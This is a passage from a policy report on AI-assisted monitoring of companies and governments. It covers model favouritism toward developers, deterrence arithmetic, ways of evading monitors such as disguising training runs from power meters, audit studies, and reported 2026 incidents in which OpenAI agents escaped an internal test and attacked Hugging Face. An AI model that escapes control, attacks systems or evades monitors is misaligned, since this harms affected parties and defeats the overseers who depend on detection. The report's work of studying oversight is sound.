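The result for xAI amounts to about 0.6 points on the judges' five-point scale, and the result for OpenAI to about 0.14. A reader would not notice a difference that small in a single answer, but it could change the order of companies in a close ranking. One story reported that xAI's model Grok had consulted Musk's posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. When asked how a user should respond, Grok replied that no changes were needed. The researchers chose that example because it was unusually favourable.

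Finke and Casper don't establish what causes the favouritism. They suggest that developers might have trained for it deliberately, that it might be a side effect of other training, or that the models might have developed the tendency themselves. At all four companies whose models showed a clear effect, the newest and most capable model was the least partial. Newer models may be less biased, or they may be better at recognising a test. The researchers also supplied the stories, so they didn't measure whether a model searching the web would overlook a scandal about its maker, which would be a worse failure in a watchdog than describing the scandal favourably.

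Finke and Casper advise journalists and researchers to use models from more than one company, or no AI at all, on politically sensitive subjects. A simple version of this rule is never to rely on a company's model alone for information about that company. Comparing models will not remove errors they share, such as those learned from the same polluted pages.

A watchdog can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the developer can't see the watchdog's questions, change the model halfway through an investigation or withdraw access. But open weights don't make a model impartial. DeepSeek's models, which are open-weight, had the second-highest partiality in the study. DFRLab also warns that developers of open-weight models are more likely to rely on public web archives and less likely to filter them rigorously. The safest arrangement is probably to use an open-weight model for confidential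 material and several companies' models for everything else, with a person reading the original wherever the models disagree.

### How much detection is enough

Evasion doesn't have to fail every time for monitoring to work. Suppose that a violator gains G if nobody detects the violation and loses L if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is p. On average the violator can expect:

(1 − p) × G − p × L

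This is negative, and violating doesn't pay, when:

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If a violator gains 10 when undetected and loses 30 when caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 10 ÷ 40, or 25%, to deter them. A monitor that misses seven violations in ten would still deter this violator, though the result is sensitive to the conditions assumed.

| Conditions | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Gain 10, loss 30 | 25% |
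| The loss falls to 10 | 50% |
| The loss stays at 30, but only half of detected violations are punished | 50% |
| The gain rises to 90 | 75% |
| Evasion costs the violator 4, whether or not it works | 15% |
| Innocent parties also face a 10% chance of losing 30 | 32.5% |

Weak enforcement can make deterrence impossible, even if every violation is detected. If a violator gains 10 when it goes unpunished and loses 30 when it is punished, deterring it takes a 25% chance of punishment. But if only one in five detected violations is punished, that chance can't exceed 20%. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, caps fines at $1 million per violation. If breaking a rule let a developer release a model early and earn an extra $10 million, the maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 91%. Lawsuits and lost customers could add to the penalty, but the developer may expect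 to avoid them.

Evasion makes detection less likely, but it may also make the violation less profitable. Suppose a monitor would catch 40% of violators who don't hide and 20% of those who do. A violator who gains 10 if missed and loses 30 if caught can expect to come out 2 ahead if hiding takes no resources, but 2 behind if it takes resources worth 4. A monitor can therefore deter violations that it would usually miss, provided that hiding them takes enough resources. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, for example, the most effective way of hiding a training run from a power meter nearly doubled the computing the run needed, whereas rewording a report takes almost no effort.

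False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a company that expects accusations whatever it does has less to lose by breaking the rules. This is why deterrence requires more detection in the last row of the table than in the first.

Repeated checks can make up for a weak monitor. If each monthly check has an independent 10% chance of catching a continuing violation, the chance of catching it within a year is 72%. But a disguise that works once may keep working, as with the runs that Kimpson and colleagues' detector repeatedly missed, so varying the checks may be better than repeating them.

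The formula assumes that the violator knows the odds and weighs gains and losses evenly. Overconfident executives may think they won't be caught, while cautious ones may obey a rule even when nobody is checking. The formula also assumes that the gain is comparable to a fine. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage over its rivals might put the gain at 1,000 against a loss of 30, and would violate a treaty unless the chance of detection exceeded 97%. Against such a government, inspectors need to find preparations early enough to stop them, as the United States did in 1995.

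### Contests between watchers and evaders

Most tests of monitoring tools use subjects who aren't trying to evade detection. To find out whether the monitors or the monitored parties have the advantage, researchers would have to let both sides adapt over several rounds.

One team could run a document-reading tool on 200 realistic safety reports, 100 of which contain a planted breach of the company's own rules. A second team would see which breaches the tool had caught and rewrite those reports, without removing or falsifying any fact that the rules require the company to disclose. The first team would then improve its tool, and both teams would try again with new reports. In each round the organisers would record the share of breaches caught, the number of false alarms and how much each team spent.

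The trend across rounds would be more informative than any single score. If the tool still caught about 60% of the breaches after five rounds, and the evaders were spending more each time for less effect, the watchers would have the advantage. If a few dollars' worth of rewording cut the detection rate in every round, the evaders would have it. With 100 breaches per round, the measured rate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to compare with the rate needed for deterrence at realistic penalties.

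Researchers should test separately how tools handle polluted evidence, using a private copy of part of the web so that they don't pollute the real one. They could choose obscure subjects, such as permits for small data centres, add false pages about each, and vary the number of accurate pages. The trial would show how many independent, accurate sources a tool needs before it stops repeating the false account. A tool that needed 20 would be of little use for local investigations, where there may be only two.

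To test whether models protect their makers, researchers could put different companies' names on the same invented breach and count how often each model missed it. About 200 reports under each name would probably be enough to reveal a drop in detection from 90% to 80%. Missed breaches are the error that matters most to a watchdog, and this test would measure them more directly than scoring the tone of an answer.

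To measure the effect of legal and financial pressure, researchers would have to ask watchdogs, in confidence, which investigations they had dropped or softened and why. A contest between pieces of software cannot measure it. The researchers should include groups that have stopped working on AI companies altogether, because those still publishing are the ones that pressure has affected least.

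## Whether exposure changes conduct

Even a watchdog that no one can evade needs somebody to act on what it finds. Investigators have used open sources to expose the conduct of governments and companies for more than a decade, and economists have measured how officials behave when they expect an audit. Most of this work used little or no AI, so it provides a baseline for judging what AI might add.

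### Famous investigations

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Bellingcat, a group of online investigators that had launched only days earlier, collected photographs and videos people had posted of a Buk missile launcher on the move. Its researchers used search engines and satellite maps, but compared the dents, painted marks and damage on the vehicle's side by eye. They traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk.

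The official investigation, led by the Netherlands, named the same brigade in 2018. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder and sentenced them to life in prison. The police also had intercepted phone calls, so nobody can say how much Bellingcat contributed to the verdict. Russia has denied responsibility and has not handed over any of the three men.

In 2021 Decker Eveleth, working with the Middlebury Institute in California, found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in western China by looking through commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists found a second field a few weeks later. People, rather than AI, did most of the searching. The discovery informed debate in other countries about China's nuclear plans, but no treaty limited the silos and China kept building. The US Defense Department later reported that China had probably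 completed three fields, with at least 300 silos, in 2022.

The 2016 Panama Papers investigation relied heavily on software. An anonymous source had leaked 11.5 million documents from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up offshore companies. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used software to make scanned pages searchable and to map the links between people and companies, so hundreds of reporters could search for names from their own countries.

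Iceland's prime minister stepped aside within days, after large protests. Pakistan's Supreme Court removed the country's prime minister the following year. By 2021, governments had recovered more than $1.3 billion in taxes and penalties, by the consortium's count. O'Donovan, Wagner and Zeume (2019) estimated in *The Value of Offshore Secrets* that the leak reduced the combined market value of 397 listed companies with links to the exposed offshore firms by $135 billion. But the software would have had nothing to read without the leak, so the case supports the inspection view at least as well as the open-information view.

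The New York Times used AI more directly in December 2023, when it trained software to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. The software found more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters checked them by hand and counted 208 that were large enough to suggest 2,000-pound bombs. In May 2024 the United States held back a shipment of such bombs to Israel, but President Biden gave Israel's planned assault on Rafah as his reason, and there is no good evidence that the investigation influenced him. The next administration released the shipment in January 2025.

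Even when exposure leads to punishment, politicians can undo the punishment. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, volunteers calling themselves Sedition Hunters helped the FBI and the Capitol Police identify participants, according to Communications of the ACM. Many convictions followed, but in January 2025 President Trump granted clemency to nearly everyone charged or convicted over the attack, roughly 1,500 people.

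These cases can't show how often exposure works, because people remember the investigations that had large effects or concerned terrible events. A better estimate needs many similar cases, including dull ones.

### Checking legislators' expenses

Serenata de Amor, a Brazilian project that began in 2016, produced many dull cases. Members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies can claim back the cost of meals, fuel and travel. According to HackerNoon, four administrators checked an average of 1,500 claims a day by hand, which gave each administrator about 77 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day.

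Serenata de Amor raised its first money from the public, reaching 131% of its target, and built a program called Rosie to look for suspicious claims. Rosie flagged claims such as meals that cost far more than usual and same-day purchases in cities too far apart for one person to visit in a day. In *Serenata de Amor*, the Inter-American Development Bank lists the code as free for anyone to reuse. According to the project's documentation, the team ran Rosie by hand about once a month and used a separate command to post suspicious findings to Twitter.

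By the project's own count, Rosie flagged more than 8,000 claims. In early 2017 volunteers reviewed a batch of the flags and sent the Chamber 629 complaints about 216 deputies. Some deputies paid money back, usually small sums such as the price of a meal.

Repayment is a weak deterrent. A deputy who only has to return the money when caught loses nothing by trying, so by the deterrence calculation for watched parties, a dishonest claim is profitable on average unless detection is certain. Embarrassment also deters, but a deputy may not mind a tweet about a lunch expense. The number of flags and repayments doesn't show whether Rosie changed conduct. Researchers would need to know whether deputies made fewer dubious claims after it launched, compared with legislators in similar chambers that had no such program.

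### Audits with penalties and publicity without them

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken described a much more informative test he ran in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that government auditors would definitely check their project. The chance was normally about 4%.

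To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used. Olken's team also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared what each road should have cost with what the village claimed to have spent. About 19% of the spending was missing in villages that had been promised an audit, almost a third less than the 28% or so missing in villages that hadn't.

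Olken also tested community pressure. In some villages his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in some of these it also gave villagers anonymous comment forms. More people came to the meetings, but on average the amount of missing money hardly changed. Outside audits made a large difference, though this isn't purely a comparison between penalties and publicity, because the auditors' findings were also due to be read out in the village.

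Voters can sometimes punish exposed misconduct themselves. Since 2003 Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by lottery and audited how they spend federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared municipalities audited shortly before the 2004 local elections with those audited shortly after. Both groups had corrupt mayors, but only voters in the first group could know the auditors' findings when they voted. Where a report listed two corrupt acts, publication cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points. The reduction was about 11 points where a local radio station could spread the news.

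Audits also reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action 20% more likely, according to *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018). The lottery sometimes picked the same municipality twice, so the study could compare places that had been audited before with places facing their first audit. In the study's model of politicians' choices, most of the reduction came from mayors expecting consequences outside elections, such as prosecution, rather than from fear of voters. Unlike the 8% estimate, which comes directly from the lottery, this explanation depends on the model.

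The Brazilian effect is much smaller than the Indonesian one, perhaps because a Brazilian mayor who has been through one audit faces only a small chance of another, while the Indonesian villages in Olken's study knew they would be audited.

Giving voters information often doesn't change how they vote. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) coordinated trials in several countries, registered their combined analysis in advance, and found no overall effect on how people voted. In the Brazilian trial, researchers told voters whether official auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. A leaflet may be less persuasive than weeks of radio coverage, and an AI-written report that few people read would probably have an effect more like a leaflet's.

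For companies, the best evidence suggests that publicity improves conduct, at least when regulators can also impose penalties. From 2009 the US workplace safety regulator issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a certain amount. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared what happened around workplaces with fines just above and just below the cut-off, which were otherwise alike. One press release improved safety compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. But every employer named had already faced a fine, and the readers who improved knew that the same inspectors could visit them. Publicity added to the effect of existing penalties, and the study can't show what it would have done without them.

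### What followed the images in Memphis

The dates in the dispute over xAI's gas turbines allow a rough test of what led the company to act, though this is only one case. The relevant evidence came from records requests, aircraft and thermal cameras, without the use of AI.

The Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county for the site's permits in August 2024 and learned that there were none. It wrote to the health department that month, and xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. The thermal images that contradicted the mayor followed in April. The unpermitted turbines were still there in June, when the lawyers gave 60 days' notice that they would sue on behalf of the NAACP. The lawyers say xAI removed all of them after that letter.

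The threat of penalties seems to have had more effect than the images, but the site was also getting more power from the grid by then, so xAI may have needed fewer turbines anyway. The lawyers also needed the images to know what to complain about.

The same threat failed in Mississippi. On 16 July 2025, the day the lawyers appealed against the Memphis permit, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, just across the state line. Residents began complaining about turbine noise in November, which was the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running there. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits. Thermal drone footage shot by the news site Floodlight and published by Earthjustice shows turbines still operating there nearly two weeks later. The NAACP gave notice of a second lawsuit in February. In March xAI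 added six more turbines, and the state gave it a permit for 41.

xAI had some reason to think it was safe in Mississippi. As Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, explains, the state regulator had told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt. They sat on trailers and would each stay less than a year, so the regulator considered them mobile and temporary. A watchdog with perfect images could not have overcome that ruling, because the images showed what the regulator already allowed.

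The NAACP sued in April 2026, asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. Paying that might still be cheaper for xAI than leaving a data centre idle. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a data centre using most of the turbines' 495 megawatts would have cost more than $10 billion.

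Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reports that the federal government then tried to stop the case, arguing that the NAACP could not pursue it over the government's objection. The court refused on 19 October. On 30 October, according to Stan, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's attempt to have the case dismissed. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court.

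So far the lawsuit has not reduced the plant's pollution. After it began, the number of turbines kept growing, and the satellite study of the plant measured emissions far above what its permit implied. The ruling lets the case go ahead, but xAI could still win.

### Two complaints under California's safety law

California depends heavily on outsiders to notice when a developer breaks SB 53. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project has tried to spot violations by reading OpenAI's documents.

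The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution, since the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project believed that OpenAI lacked safeguards meant to catch a model that deceived people or hid its abilities.

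*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests had found no such ability, but it also said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. Better reading of the documents could not have settled this disagreement, because nobody could measure long-range autonomy well. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

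In July, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the safeguards disputed in the February complaint. The complaint had identified this weak point five months before it was widely reported. Enforcing the complaint might not have prevented the attack, however, because the agents ran on experimental models and nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have contained them.

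The Midas Project's September complaint, about the missing risk ratings, was less open to interpretation. OpenAI had promised to rate each new model from tier one to tier three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that the company instead assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said the new framework explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements, which may be true but doesn't supply the missing ratings.

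California eventually sued OpenAI, though apparently not because of either complaint. The state opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. The lawsuit followed on 16 November. Its title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

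The California Attorney General's suit against OpenAI overlaps somewhat with the Midas Project's earlier allegations. The Attorney General accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The state is seeking money and an order to stop the risky activities, but has not yet obtained either.

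SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. At a legislative hearing in August, a state emergency official said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law requires companies to report only certain incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and the agents had escaped during an internal test. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step that will generate evidence for later ones, but they also want California to make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

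The public learned a good deal from outside investigators, though OpenAI limited what they could examine. Mission Local reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Journalists can still find conduct that falls outside such limits. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

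### Who is allowed to sue

Exposure has sometimes changed conduct without a formal penalty, but the evidence for the open-information view is modest. Iceland's prime minister left office before any court had ruled, but he depended on voters and a coalition to stay in power. Some Brazilian deputies repaid small sums after exposure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks AI companies, yet their average score fell in 2025, partly because the index's method changed. The measured effects are largest where an authority could punish what the exposure revealed.

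This evidence fits the enforcement view, but its supporters sometimes treat the set of enforcers as fixed. In Memphis, the images did not persuade the county, but they helped a campaign group pursue legal action under the federal Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. When the Justice Department tried to end the Mississippi case, the same provision allowed it to continue.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can publish a finding but must then wait for that office to act. Whether outsiders can sue probably matters more to the value of AI monitoring than another improvement in the software would. If they can, evidence that is easier to gather lets them bring more cases, rather than mostly adding to one office's backlog, as it may under a law like SB 53. But companies would also have to answer more weak cases, because AI would make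 those easier to produce too.

These cases also support the inspection view. The Panama Papers required a leak, Olken's engineers had to dig up the roads, and the Brazilian auditors had a right to see the accounts. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI systems that escape human control, drawing on interviews with 14 practitioners. They found that open-source intelligence is worth using now but cannot by itself detect such escapes in real time or with high confidence. Many of the most useful traces, such as a company's logs of what its models did, are private. As an example of what public material can still provide, they cite the Loss of Control Observatory, which has collected hundreds of incidents of worrying AI behaviour from conversations that users shared online.

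### Has AI made exposure work better?

AI clearly lets investigators check more things, but it is much less clear that a violation found by AI is more likely to stop than one found by a person. It might be less likely to stop if officials and readers tire of constant findings or have seen too many false ones.

The most promising use of AI may be to show people who already have power where to investigate. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025) trained a model on Brazilian municipal budgets to predict where auditors would find corruption. In their simulations, auditors who followed the model found almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as auditors who chose by lottery, with the same number of audits. However, a municipality that knew its predicted risk was low would have less reason to fear an audit, so the government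 would want to keep some audits random.

Brazil could turn that simulation into an experiment. It could choose half of its audits by lottery and half with the model, then return after two years to measure how much corruption remained in each group and in municipalities that had not been audited. The 8% reduction from ordinary audits would be the benchmark. If the model found twice as much corruption but later conduct improved no more than under the lottery, AI would have improved detection without making exposure more effective.

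To test whether publicity changes conduct, a watchdog could use AI to look for minor breaches of published rules, such as late emissions reports or missing permit documents at industrial sites. People would confirm each breach. Dangerous breaches would go to the regulator at once and stay out of the trial. For each of the others, the watchdog would randomly decide whether to keep it private for six months, publish it, report it to the regulator, or both publish and report it. If 20% of companies fixed such problems unprompted and publication raised that to 30%, the trial would need about 300 breaches in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

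A second team would search the same kinds of records with the same budget but without AI, and its findings would go through the same random assignment. The researchers could then compare how many breaches companies corrected for each $1,000 spent, and how many false accusations each team made before people checked its findings. They should also vary how many findings they publish in a week. If the hundredth finding prompted as many corrections as the first, the open-information view would be right that cheap analysis can by itself strengthen accountability. If corrections rose only when a regulator also received the evidence, watchdogs would do better to spend any additional money on lawyers.
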